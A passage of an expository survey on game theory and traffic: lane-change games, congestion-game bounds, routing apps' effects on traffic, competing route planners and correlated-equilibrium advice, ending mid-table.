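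The 2008 departure-time model avoided this problem because its score for a time slot rises with the number of drivers until the slot is full, so an empty slot scores zero. Difference rewards would work with either score, since they align agents with whatever measure the designer chooses, even one that gives traffic jams a high score.

### Later versions

The beach problem has stayed in use longer than the lane problem. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a collection of test problems for agents with several objectives. In this version, tourists belong to two types, and each section has a second score for an even mix of the two. Agents receive rewards only at the last step, because in an earlier two-objective version the best achievable results changed with the number of steps. The crowding score keeps the old formula, so on that objective alone, the best outcome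 for an overfull beach is still to overcrowd one section and spare the others. The collection also has a route-choice game with travel time and monetary cost as its objectives, and its maps include the Braess network.

More recent studies using the collection tend to choose other tasks. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) uses walking robots and drones, and *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses drones that catch or escort a target. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) uses a problem similar to the beach one and treats the crowd as a continuous population. Holidaymakers step left, step right or stay put, and they want to be near a bar but away from other people. The bar becomes less attractive once more than a tenth of them are there.

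*Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) studies self-interested automated vehicles in mixed traffic. It uses the same three moves (change left, change right or keep the lane), but each vehicle's reward is its own speed minus a penalty for changing lanes, with no fixed weights or capacities.

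## Changing lanes next to another vehicle

In the Traffic Lane Domain, a car can always move into the next lane, and its reward depends only on how many cars are in that lane. On a real road, a driver also needs a gap, and whether there is one often depends on the driver coming up behind in the target lane.

### Who goes first

Ji, Ramezani and Levinson (2023), in *Pricing lane changes*, give each of these two drivers two options. The lane changer can move over or stay, and the follower can yield or close the gap. Their example for dense traffic has these payoffs, which combine speed and crash risk, with the lane changer's first:

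| | Follower closes the gap | Follower yields |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer moves over | 2, 2 | 10, 5 |
| Lane changer stays | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

The game has two pure equilibria, and in each one driver goes first and the other gives way. The drivers' payoffs total 15 in one and 16 in the other, compared with 12 if both hold back and leave the gap unused. Ji and colleagues instead mark the outcome in which both insist as the equilibrium, but from there the lane changer would gain 4 by staying in its lane, and the follower would gain 3 by yielding.

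The difficulty is agreeing on who goes first. In the game's third equilibrium, the lane changer moves over with probability 4/7 and the follower closes the gap with probability 1/2, so they clash in two of every seven encounters and their total averages only about 11.4. A recommender could prevent these clashes by telling each driver who should go first, since neither would gain by disobeying alone. In the ten-driver bridge game, by contrast, the drivers sent round the ring road could save time by disobeying.

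In light traffic, the two drivers' interests don't conflict. In Ji and colleagues' example, the gaps are so large that both drivers get 10 by insisting, which is the best outcome for each.

Researchers classify such games by what one driver gets in each of the four outcomes. If "cooperating" means driving considerately and "defecting" means pushing ahead, the payoffs might be:

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Only this driver cooperates (S) | Only this driver defects (T) | Both defect (P) |
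|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

- In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays whatever the other driver does, but both would be better off if both cooperated.
- In a stag hunt, cooperating pays if the other driver cooperates, and defecting pays if the other defects.
- In a game of chicken, it pays to do the opposite of what the other driver does.

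The dense-traffic example is a game of chicken, except that the lane changer gets 6 for staying whatever the follower does.

### A road full of lane changers

A lane change also affects drivers outside the two-player game. Ji and colleagues cite an estimate that one optional lane change delays four or five surrounding vehicles. In *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues studied what happens when many drivers change lanes to get ahead.

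They simulated a two-lane ring road, which keeps the number of vehicles constant. Cooperators stay in their starting lane, and defectors switch lanes to get ahead. Each driver's payoff is their average speed, and the payoff for the group is the flow, meaning how many vehicles pass a point in a given time. Tanimoto and colleagues varied the share of cooperators at eight densities, where a density of 1 would be a completely full road:

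| Density | Who is faster | When flow is highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No real difference | No real difference |
| 0.141 | Defectors | Everyone defects |
| 0.155 | Defectors | Everyone cooperates, by a small margin |
| 0.179 | Defectors | Everyone defects |
| 0.194 | Defectors | More than half cooperate |
| 0.211 | Defectors | Everyone cooperates |
| 0.244 | Defectors | Some cooperate, but fewer than half |
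| 0.6 | Defectors | Everyone defects |

The prisoner's dilemmas and their weaker variants appear when traffic is dense but still fast. On a nearly empty road, almost everyone drives at top speed and has no reason to change lanes. In a jam, a vehicle that changes lanes fills a small space that would otherwise go unused, so the move helps traffic as a whole.

Such traffic is metastable, meaning it can keep flowing quickly until something disturbs it. Drivers in this state have a strong incentive to change lanes because other vehicles surround them. When one driver switches, others may follow, and the disturbance turns the fast flow into a jam. In simulations with only defectors, the metastable state never appeared.

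Switching is good for everyone at a density of 0.179, but there are prisoner's dilemmas at both a lower density (0.155) and a higher one (0.211). An experiment at a single density could therefore easily be misleading about whether lane changing is harmful.

The same research group had earlier studied a road that narrows from two lanes to one. Defectors used whichever lane was less crowded and cut in just before the closure. This created a prisoner's dilemma in dense traffic, but not in free-flowing traffic or jams. *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow* (Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues, 2014) found similar dilemmas on a road without a bottleneck when defectors ignored the rules on speed and lane changing.

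### Lane changes on real roads

The simulations use assumed driver preferences. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) tried to infer these preferences from real traffic in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*. They used recordings that Waymo's automated vehicles made of themselves and the vehicles around them in several US cities. Each 20-second recording gives every vehicle's position ten times a second. They found 7,636 lane changes in which they could track the lane changer, the vehicle behind it in the target lane and the vehicle ahead.

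An algorithm then sorted the lane changers into two groups by ten features of their driving, and the followers into two groups by four features. Chung and colleagues labelled the gentler group in each role cooperative. Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the others, and crossed the line at a shallower angle. Cooperative followers slowed down by an average of 5 metres per second, while the others sped up by 1.5. Some of the followers labelled cooperative may not have been cooperating, since a driver who brakes hard because someone has cut in looks much the same as one who makes room willingly.

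By this measure, the Waymo vehicles cooperated more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes (69.0% of cases, compared with 57.9%) and when following (33.1%, compared with 26.1%). Human followers also cooperated more often when a Waymo vehicle moved in front of them (32%) than when another human did (25%). These are raw percentages, so differences in where and when the vehicles drove could explain part of these gaps.

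To estimate payoffs, Chung and colleagues assumed that drivers usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. If the other driver cooperates with probability q, the advantage of cooperating is

A = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

and the driver cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λA)). A driver with λ = 0 chooses at random, and a higher λ means more consistent choices. Each driver's q must match the other's actual probability of cooperating, which makes the outcome a quantal response equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium that allows for error. The payoffs depend on 11 measurements from just before the lane change, such as speeds and gaps, and P is fixed at zero. Chung and colleagues chose the coefficients that best explained the drivers' behaviour.

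Automated vehicles had a higher λ than human drivers when the other driver was human. As lane changers, they had a λ of 1.82, compared with 1.23 for humans. On lane changes held back for testing, the model predicted the total number of cooperative choices almost exactly but predicted individual outcomes only moderately well.

Chung and colleagues count a situation as a social dilemma for a driver if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, cooperating alone and an even chance of being the only cooperator or the only defector, but the driver still has some reason to defect. They found:

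| Type of game | For the lane changer | For the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| No dilemma | 7,367 | 6,788 |

Lane changers faced a dilemma in about 4% of cases and followers in about 11%. Both drivers faced one in only 33 of the 7,636 lane changes, all between two humans. Followers faced dilemmas more often when one of the vehicles was automated, in 15% of cases when it was the follower and 17% when it was the lane changer, compared with 9% between two humans.

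The equation for A gives a reason to treat these counts with caution. Adding the same amount to R and T changes neither A nor how drivers would behave. Their behaviour can therefore show whether they are tempted to defect, but not how much they gain when the other driver cooperates. The test for a dilemma depends on that gain because it compares R with P and S, so the counts must depend partly on the fitting procedure, which penalised large coefficients.

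The data also exclude lane changes that failed because the follower refused to yield. Conflict may be sharpest in these cases, and their absence could partly explain why games of chicken are so rare in the table. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are missing. They present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

Finally, they simulated how behaviour might spread among 400 vehicles on a grid. Each vehicle started out either always cooperating or always defecting. At every step the vehicles played one of the recorded situations with their neighbours, and could then copy the strategy of a neighbour of the same type (automated or human-driven), most often one with a higher payoff. At the start, 51% of automated and 42% of human-driven vehicles cooperated. Cooperation rose overall whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or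 80% of traffic. However, the recordings contain no lane changes between two automated vehicles, so Chung and colleagues had to assume that these vehicles treat each other as they treat humans. The simulated drivers can also see how well their neighbours do, which is rarely possible among strangers on a motorway.

### Driving as a congestion game

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) model driving itself as a congestion game. They divide the road into small squares and time into short steps, and treat each square at each time step as a separate resource, because two cars can use the same stretch of lane ten seconds apart but not at the same moment. Each driver chooses a whole trajectory, which is a set of these resources.

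With this grid alone, a car would incur no penalty from other cars until it collided with one. Zanardi and colleagues therefore add copies of the grid on which each car takes up more space than its real size. In one example, a car occupies a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres on the first copy, 3.5 on the second and 6 on the third. Two cars that pass close to each other overlap only on the later copies, where the designer can set a smaller penalty for overlapping. Each driver also has personal penalties, such as for travel time and hard braking, which depend only on their own trajectory.

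Driving is formally a congestion game if drivers commit to whole trajectories in advance, affect one another only through distance, and incur the same penalty as everyone else who uses the same resource. The game then has a potential function and at least one pure Nash equilibrium.

If that cost rises linearly with the number of cars, the worst equilibrium costs at most 2.5 times as much as the optimum, the same bound as for finitely many drivers choosing routes. If it rises with the square of the number, the bound is about 9.6. Personal costs bring the bound down. Suppose that, at every equilibrium and optimum, each driver's personal cost is at least α times their cost from being close to others. With linear costs, the bound becomes

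(5 + 3α) / (2 + 3α)

This ratio is 2.5 when α is 0 and 1.6 when α is 1, and it approaches 1 as α grows. But a low ratio doesn't guarantee safe driving, because when personal costs are large, the ratio can be close to 1 even if cars come much closer together than they would at the optimum.

Equal costs are a strong assumption, since a nearby lorry endangers a motorcyclist more than the motorcycle endangers the lorry driver. In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every pair of vehicles two weights, one for how much each vehicle's cost depends on being near the other. When the weights are unequal, an exact potential generally doesn't exist, so Hu and colleagues construct an approximate one. Minimising it gives an outcome in which no vehicle could gain more than a limited amount by changing its policy.

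Multiplying each vehicle's costs by its own positive constant can sometimes remove the error altogether, because it can make the weights match without changing what is best for any vehicle. This always works for two vehicles whose costs both depend on the distance between them. With more vehicles, it works if the product of the weights around every loop of vehicles is the same in both directions.

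When the weights are equal, the equilibrium that minimises the potential has a total cost at most twice that of the optimum. The potential includes the cost of each close encounter once, while the total cost includes it twice, once for each vehicle, so the total is always between one and two times the potential. The bound applies only to this equilibrium, and others could be worse.

Real drivers react to one another instead of fixing a trajectory in advance. Zanardi and colleagues studied this case by training simulated vehicles with reinforcement learning at an intersection and at a merge, with two to four vehicles at a time. They treated vehicles that had learned separately as being at an equilibrium, and used a single policy that controlled all the vehicles as an estimate of the optimum. After 5 to 10 successful training runs per scenario, they compared the worst equilibrium with the best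 outcome they had found:

| Vehicles | Intersection | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that central control would bring only marginal improvements. That seems too strong for the two-vehicle merge, where a ratio of 1.41 means coordination could cut the cost by 29%. The true ratios could also be higher, because a few training runs are unlikely to find the worst equilibrium.

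### Conventions that clash

Separate training runs also produced what Zanardi and colleagues call different driving cultures. The vehicles learned to cross the intersection in one order in one run and in a different order in another. Each order works if all the vehicles have learned it, but vehicles from different runs might not coordinate with each other.

Another group of researchers tested such a mismatch with language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on US driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle. They trained a second copy on Indian rules that told drivers to move left. In the test, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described the scene to both copies, and each chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

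The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while two copies without the special training failed in only 2 of 40 (5%). Both models were supposed to let the ambulance through, so their goals did not conflict. The high failure rate is unsurprising, because the researchers had trained the models to do opposite things. More capable models could make the same mistake if neither could find out which convention the other was following.

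### Paying for the gap

A toll or a reward could also settle which driver goes first. In the dense-traffic example of Ji and colleagues, a toll of 5 on lane changes would reduce the lane changer's payoff for moving over from 10 to 5 when the follower yields. Staying in lane, which has a payoff of 6, would then always be better. The follower would close the gap, the total payoff would be 16, and nobody would pay the toll. A reward of 5 for yielding would instead lead the follower to yield and the lane changer to move over.

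In *Pay to change lanes*, Lin, Li and Jabari (2019) let connected vehicles pay each other directly. In their example, changing lanes would save driver A 2.26 seconds, worth $0.0062 at A's rate of $10 an hour. Keeping A out would save driver B 0.34 seconds, worth $0.0023 at B's rate of $25 an hour. A gains more, so A changes lanes and pays B half of the $0.0062, or $0.0031, which is more than B loses by letting A in. If B had more to gain, B would pay A to stay in its lane. A driver could exploit that rule by asking for lane changes they don't want.

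Lin and colleagues simulated these payments on a two-lane road. Drivers who valued their time highly generally paid and travelled faster, while the others earned money and lost time. Both groups were usually better off when time and money were counted together. The benefit was largest in heavy traffic that still left room to change lanes, and close to zero on empty or completely jammed roads. In heavy traffic, drivers did not benefit from lying about how much they valued their time. However, average speeds barely improved, so the time some drivers saved was mostly time that others lost. Two drivers agreeing on a payment also have no reason to consider the delay to everyone behind them.

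Ji and colleagues tested two tolls that charge for changing lanes, rather than for using a road as a marginal-cost toll does. The local toll is different for each pair of vehicles and is meant to bring them close to the best outcome for the pair. The global toll is the same for everyone who changes lanes on a section of road at a given time, and is meant to spread traffic evenly across the lanes. Both schemes also reward followers who yield.

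They fitted their model of drivers to recordings from two California motorways, where it correctly predicted the actions of both drivers in about 87% of test cases. They then simulated half an hour of traffic on a 640-metre section with 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane:

| Change compared with no toll | Local toll | Global toll |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | −26.5% | −6.2% |
| Total travel time | −20.1% | −24.3% |
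| Near-collisions | −81.5% | −83.4% |

The global toll saved more time even though it prevented far fewer lane changes, which suggests that travel time depends more on which lane changes drivers make than on how many. With 1,500 vehicles an hour in each lane, neither toll reduced travel time significantly, but near-collisions fell by 62% with the local toll and 40% with the global one. Both schemes collected more in tolls than they paid out in rewards. Ji and colleagues recommend starting with the global toll, which could use existing traffic sensors, while the local toll would need detailed data from vehicles.

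## What routing apps do to traffic

A routing app can only recommend routes, but when many drivers use the same app, its recommendations change the traffic it has just measured.

### From location reports to routes

The data come from drivers' phones, which report their location and speed. According to *Your navigation app is making traffic unmanageable*, app providers first used these data to estimate realistic speeds on each road at different times of day. As mobile networks improved, providers began to offer traffic information in nearly real time, and the most popular apps in an area had quite accurate estimates.

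Routing apps divide the length of each road segment by its estimated speed to get a travel time, then use a shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the lowest total time. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, points out that this calculation includes only travel time, so a street with a primary school counts the same as any other equally fast street.

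The calculation also treats travel times as fixed. This is harmless for one driver, who barely affects them, but not for thousands of drivers who get the same advice. Suppose two identical roads each take as many minutes as the percentage of traffic on them, and 60% of drivers use the first road. The second takes only 40 minutes, so the app recommends it to all its users, who make up a share s of the drivers on each road. The first road's load falls to 60(1 − s), and the second road's rises to 40 + 60s:

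| Share s following the app | Loads | App users' trip | Other drivers' average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | – | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 1/6 | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 40 and 60 | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| 1/2 | 30 and 70 | 70 | 46 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 and 100 | 100 | – | 100 |

The average trip gets shorter as more drivers follow the app, until a sixth of them do and the loads are equal. The benefit then shrinks and is gone when a third follow it. Beyond that, the average trip is longer than it was without the app. The app's users fare worst. If half of all drivers follow its advice, the users' trips take 70 minutes instead of the 40 they expected.

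The first road is now emptier. If the app recommends it to all its users the next day, and the other drivers keep to their usual roads, the loads become 80 and 20. The day after, they return to 30 and 70. Learners who adjust too sharply overshoot in the same way, but here a single program can cause it.

More frequent updates help because the app can stop recommending a road once it fills up. The app can also include the effect of its own advice in the forecast. When half of all drivers use it, the others put a load of 30 on the first road and 20 on the second. The app can then send 20 to the first and 30 to the second, and correctly forecast 50 minutes for both. It can balance the roads this way whenever at least a sixth of drivers follow it, so the harm comes from giving all users the same advice, not from having too many users.

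Cabannes describes a simulation of the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles in which the routing app used only current and past conditions. More than 75,000 vehicles entered the network each hour, and the experiment varied the share of drivers using the app on one journey from 10% to 90%. As this share grew, drivers generally had less to gain from switching routes. But the possible gain rose slightly at 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%, because many app users had moved to routes that looked fast and turned out to be slow. Cabannes concludes that above 30% the app's predictions get worse unless they account for the app's own effect on traffic. The exact threshold probably depends on the roads, since the experiment varied app use on only one journey, and the app updated its travel times every minute.

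An app that relies on users' reports also gets little data about roads its users avoid. In the model of *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020), app users and other drivers can form different beliefs about travel times and end up on different routes. App users then either gain at the others' expense or lose time through "informational lock-in". Total travel time doesn't fall in either case.

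### What happens as more drivers use apps

Without apps, drivers passing through a city tend to keep to the main roads. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) therefore models app users, who take the fastest route, separately from other drivers, who know little about minor roads. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes the paper's results for Los Angeles. App routing could triple traffic on low-capacity roads while reducing it by only 10% on high-capacity ones. Drivers would cover fewer miles in total and, according to Boing Boing, spend less time driving, but residential streets would become congested.

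Shortcuts can stop saving time even when only a small share of drivers use routing apps. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty et al., 2017) models a stretch of the I-210 with two parallel city roads. In this model, travel times on the three routes become equal when about 17% of drivers use an app.

Cabannes proves that, in models of this kind, the average time a driver could save by switching never increases as app use grows, and falls to zero when everyone uses an app. Apps therefore move traffic towards the selfish equilibrium, which may be better or worse than the traffic before them. Two examples on a Braess network show both possibilities. Roads A–B and C–D take 1 + x units of time when a share x of drivers use them, A–C and B–D always take 2, and the link from B to C takes 0.25. App users know every road from A to D. In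 the first example, the other drivers know only the route over the link, and in the second they know every road except the link. Solving for the equilibrium gives these travel times:

| Share using the app | First example: app users | First example: others | Second example: app users | Second example: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4.25 | – | 3.50 |
| 25% | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
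| 100% | 3.75 | – | 3.75 | – |

In the first example, the app relieves an overcrowded link and everyone gains. In the second, the first few users cut their trips to about 3.25, but once more than a quarter of drivers use the app, even its users take longer than they would if nobody had it. Both examples end with the same traffic, and the app looks helpful in one and harmful in the other only because the drivers without it knew different roads in each example. Any estimate of an app's effect therefore depends heavily on how uninformed drivers behave.

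Road measurements show traffic moving to side streets more clearly than they show a change in total delay. According to Cabannes, rush-hour traffic leaving I-210 between 2013 and 2017 grew to 1.5 times its earlier level at one exit and 3 times at another, both on routes that Google Maps often suggested. Trips on four alternative routes took about 20% longer in 2015 than in 2014, while the freeway trip stayed at around 15 minutes. These data don't show where the drivers were going, so growth in local traffic could explain part of the change. In Leonia, New Jersey, the mayor said daily traffic on one road had risen from 4,000 to 14,000 vehicles in three years. The town closed 60 streets to through traffic at rush hour in 2018, but a court overturned the restrictions within months.

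In 2018 Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers behind the Los Angeles model, called the effect on whole regions "an open problem" in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*. Later simulations have given mixed answers. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, drivers routed by Google Maps saved 6.5% of their travel time, but that figure doesn't include everyone else on the road.

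Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes requested from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They measured carbon dioxide emissions rather than delay, though emissions depend partly on congestion. In heavy traffic, emissions fell when a few drivers used a service, but the results at higher levels of use depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% of drivers used Bing Maps or 40% used Google Maps. Widespread use there raised emissions above the level with no app, by 9.1% for Bing Maps and 2.2% for Google Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services sent drivers in Rome onto major roads that were already busy, while the roads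 they favoured in Milan had spare capacity.

The services in this study gave routes for typical traffic, so their advice couldn't respond to jams in the simulation. An app using live traffic data might have moved drivers off the crowded roads, or sent them all to other roads and crowded those instead.

The strongest field evidence concerns better advice rather than more users. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment by Google in ten US cities. The researchers chose about 100 congested road segments in each city and changed Google Maps to favour routes around them that took about as long. They switched each whole city between the usual and modified versions on alternate days. Assigning individual drivers to a version at random would have worked less well, because diverting one driver also changes the traffic for drivers in the comparison group.

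The change altered the recommendations for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic. At the busiest times, the increase across all affected segments was about 0.5%. The experiment shows that advice can reduce congestion without tolls or compulsion, although the gains were small and drivers gave up little time by following it. It doesn't show whether cities are better off with apps than without them.

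### When knowing more roads makes drivers slower

The second Braess example is an informational Braess paradox (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016, *Informational Braess' Paradox*). One group of drivers learns of additional roads while other drivers learn nothing new, and that group ends up with longer trips. In the paper's model, each driver takes the fastest route among the roads they know, and traffic settles when no driver knows of a faster one.

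The paradox can occur even on networks where the ordinary Braess paradox is impossible. In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or travel through a midpoint, with a choice of two roads before it and two after it. There are 3.25 units of traffic in group 1 and 1 unit in group 2. At first, group 1 knows roads 2 and 3 and the direct road, and group 2 knows roads 1 and 4 and the direct road. Group 1 then learns of road 1:

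| Road | Travel time at load x | Load before | Load after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1, to the midpoint | x/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Road 2, to the midpoint | x + 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Road 3, from the midpoint | 4x/3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Road 4, from the midpoint | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct road | x | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Before the change, every trip takes 2.5. Group 1's drivers then switch from road 2 to road 1, which is faster. This slows road 1 for group 2, so all of group 2's drivers move to the direct road, which most of group 1 already uses. Every trip now takes 2.75, or 10% longer, including trips by the drivers who learned about the new road.

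For drivers who share a start and a destination, Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly which networks are safe. In the simplest safe networks, every route includes at least one road that no other route uses, as with parallel roads. Networks made by joining these end to end are also safe. On every other network, some combination of travel times and driver knowledge produces the paradox. The example would be safe without the direct road, because it would then be two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end.

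Few real road networks are safe in this sense, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. It may still be uncommon, since the theorem shows only that some travel times would cause it, and a given city's roads may not have those travel times. The risk is also smaller when a single uninformed group catches up with drivers who already know every road, because the paradox is then possible only on networks where the ordinary Braess paradox is also possible.

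### Competing apps

Drivers don't all use the same app. *Fighting for Routes* studies what it calls a network control game, in which several route planners each control a fixed share of traffic and minimise the total travel time of their own users. Each planner accounts for the delay its users cause one another, but not the delay they cause a rival's users.

Suppose two planners each control half the traffic on Pigou's two roads (an hour by the ring road, x hours by the bridge at load x) and send shares x₁ and x₂ over the bridge. The first planner's users spend a total of

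x₁(x₁ + x₂) + (1/2 − x₁)

hours travelling. This is lowest when 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second planner's condition is the same with the roles reversed. Each therefore sends a third of all traffic over the bridge. With more planners of equal size, the outcome moves towards that of selfish drivers:

| Planners | Traffic on the bridge | Average trip | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1 |
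| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes | 1.04 |
| 3 | 75% | 48.8 minutes | 1.08 |
| 10 | 91% | 55 minutes | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60 minutes | 1.33 |

So two or three planners avoid most of the waste. If the bridge instead takes x⁴ hours, the price of anarchy is about 1.06 with two planners and 1.16 with three, compared with 2.15 for selfish drivers. *Fighting for Routes* presents such ratios as the worst case on any network.

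The article also says that the game has a potential function and therefore essentially only one equilibrium. This argument conflicts with the article's own example, because the function is lowest when everyone takes the bridge, but two planners send only two thirds of the traffic there. The figures in the table don't depend on this argument, since solving the planners' conditions directly gives a single equilibrium.

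To test whether learning programs would behave as predicted, the researchers had one, two or three reinforcement-learning planners route traffic on a Braess network for 100 rounds at a time. The planners used an actor–critic method, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. With linear travel times, the lowest possible total travel time over 100 rounds was 150 and the highest was 200. The theory predicts about 156 for two planners and 162.5 for three, and the planners learned to route traffic with totals close to those predicted. Each setting had only three runs, but the result suggests that better learning won't remove the extra travel time while the planners have separate goals.

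Total travel time can rise when drivers choose their planner. Suppose one planner has 20% of the traffic on Pigou's roads and the other has 80%. The small planner sends all its users over the bridge, where the trip takes 36 minutes. The large one keeps half of its users on the ring road to limit congestion, so its users average 48 minutes. Drivers therefore move to the small planner until the two are the same size, which is when total travel time is highest. With only two planners, the overall average rises slightly, from 45.6 to 46.7 minutes. The model keeps the number of planners fixed, but it might grow, because a newcomer could attract drivers in the same way.

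Real apps may already be closer to the bottom of the table. Keimer and colleagues note that apps give each user the route that is shortest for that user, without coordinating even the users of the same app. The planners in the model also have full control over their users' routes. With two equal planners, each sends a third of its users onto the ring road, which takes an hour, while the bridge takes 40 minutes. Real drivers sent to the ring road could take the bridge instead. Bayen suggested in 2018 that apps should spread drivers over different routes, which would require competing companies to work together.

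### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AI agents that consult a shared adviser could run into the same problem as drivers who use one app. Suppose many agents ask a forecasting service which of several computer servers is least busy. They don't have to follow its advice, but if they all get the same answer and follow it, that server fills up and the forecast is wrong. As with the two roads, the service could prevent this by recommending different servers to different agents and including the effect of its recommendations in the forecast.

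The models in this section assume that everyone wants a short trip. Agents may work for people who want different things, such as speed, low cost or reliability, so there may be no single total for an adviser to minimise. The adviser's owner may have other aims too. A company that earns money from its users might refuse to send any of them on a slower route, even if the detour would save time for the rest.

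These models also leave out trust, since their app users follow every recommendation. An agent might start to ignore the adviser after several bad forecasts, or if it suspects the adviser of favouring others. The modelled drivers don't talk to one another either. AI agents could exchange messages and agree to take turns, perhaps without needing an adviser. They could also compare recommendations and find out which of them the adviser is sending to the slower option.

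## When a driver has reason to follow a recommendation

Drivers can ignore a route that looks slow, so a recommender has to give advice that improves traffic and that drivers would still follow if they knew how the recommender worked.

### Correlated equilibrium and obedience

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann described an equilibrium for players who receive private signals from a common source. In a routing game, a recommender draws a complete outcome at random from a rule that everyone knows, such as "nine drivers on the bridge and one on the ring road, with the one picked by lot". It then tells each driver only their own route. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if no driver expects to gain by ignoring the recommendation while everyone else follows theirs. Write P(s) for the probability of outcome s. The obedience condition for driver i and a recommended route a is

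sum of P(s) · [i's cost on a] ≤ sum of P(s) · [i's cost after switching alone to b]

Both sums run over the outcomes in which driver i hears "take a". The condition must hold for every driver, every route a and every alternative b. A recommended route therefore only has to be the fastest on average over the days when the driver gets that recommendation, so it can be slower than an alternative on some of them.

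If a game has several equilibria, advice can select a good one, as when a recommender tells two drivers which of them should go first at a lane change. In the ten-driver bridge game, advice can do little more than that. Suppose the recommender sends k drivers over the bridge. A driver sent round the ring road takes 10 minutes but could cross the bridge in k + 1. Disobeying saves time if k is 8 or less, and makes no difference if k is 9 or 10. Varying k from day to day doesn't help, because a ring-road driver never saves time by obeying and so can't make up for the days when obeying takes longer. The lowest total travel time that drivers have reason to accept is therefore 91 minutes, compared with 100 at the worst equilibrium and 75 at the optimum.

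### Why advice fails when travel times are known

Even this small gain disappears when traffic is modeled as a continuous flow. In *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) study drivers who know how each road's travel time depends on its load. They prove that if roads never get faster with more traffic, and each road takes the same time for everyone on it, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of ordinary equilibria. These equilibria all have the same travel times, so advice that drivers follow does not change how long any trip takes.

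Pigou's two roads show why. Suppose the recommender sends a share x of the drivers over the bridge, where x can vary from day to day. A driver sent round the ring road spends an hour and could save 1 − x hours by taking the bridge instead. A share 1 − x of the drivers get this recommendation, so their individual savings add up to (1 − x)² hours. Drivers will obey only if this total averages zero or less over all days. A square is never negative, so x must always be 1, which is the selfish equilibrium.

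Recommendations cannot fix the Braess network for the same reason. Drivers sent along an outer route could always save time by crossing the link.

Randomizing the advice doesn't help. More drivers hear "take the bridge" on days when the recommender sends more of them there, so hearing it is a sign that the bridge will be crowded. For general networks, Koessler and colleagues use Beckmann's potential. If the recommended outcomes had a higher average potential than the equilibrium, some drivers could gain by ignoring all advice and always taking the same route.

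With a finite number of drivers, correlated equilibria approach the Wardrop equilibrium as each driver's effect on traffic shrinks. Koessler and colleagues note that earlier work found large gains from correlated advice in games with many players, but only in examples where some players still substantially affected the others.

The result depends on crowding always being bad. The counterexample is a bar that is unpleasant when empty or packed. Staying at home costs 1, and going costs 0 if half the population is there but 2 if nobody or everybody is. At every ordinary equilibrium the average cost is 1. A recommender can lower it to 2/3 by telling everyone to stay at home with probability 1/3 and otherwise sending a random half to the bar. People told to go know that the bar will be half full. People told to stay face even odds that it is half full or empty, so going would cost them 1 on average,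 the same as staying.

### A bridge with good days and bad days

Advice can also help on ordinary roads if the recommender knows something that drivers don't. Suppose the ring road always takes one hour. The bridge takes x hours on good days and x + 1 on bad days, perhaps because of an accident, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. Drivers know all this, but only the recommender knows which kind of day it is.

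| | On the bridge, good days | On the bridge, bad days | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
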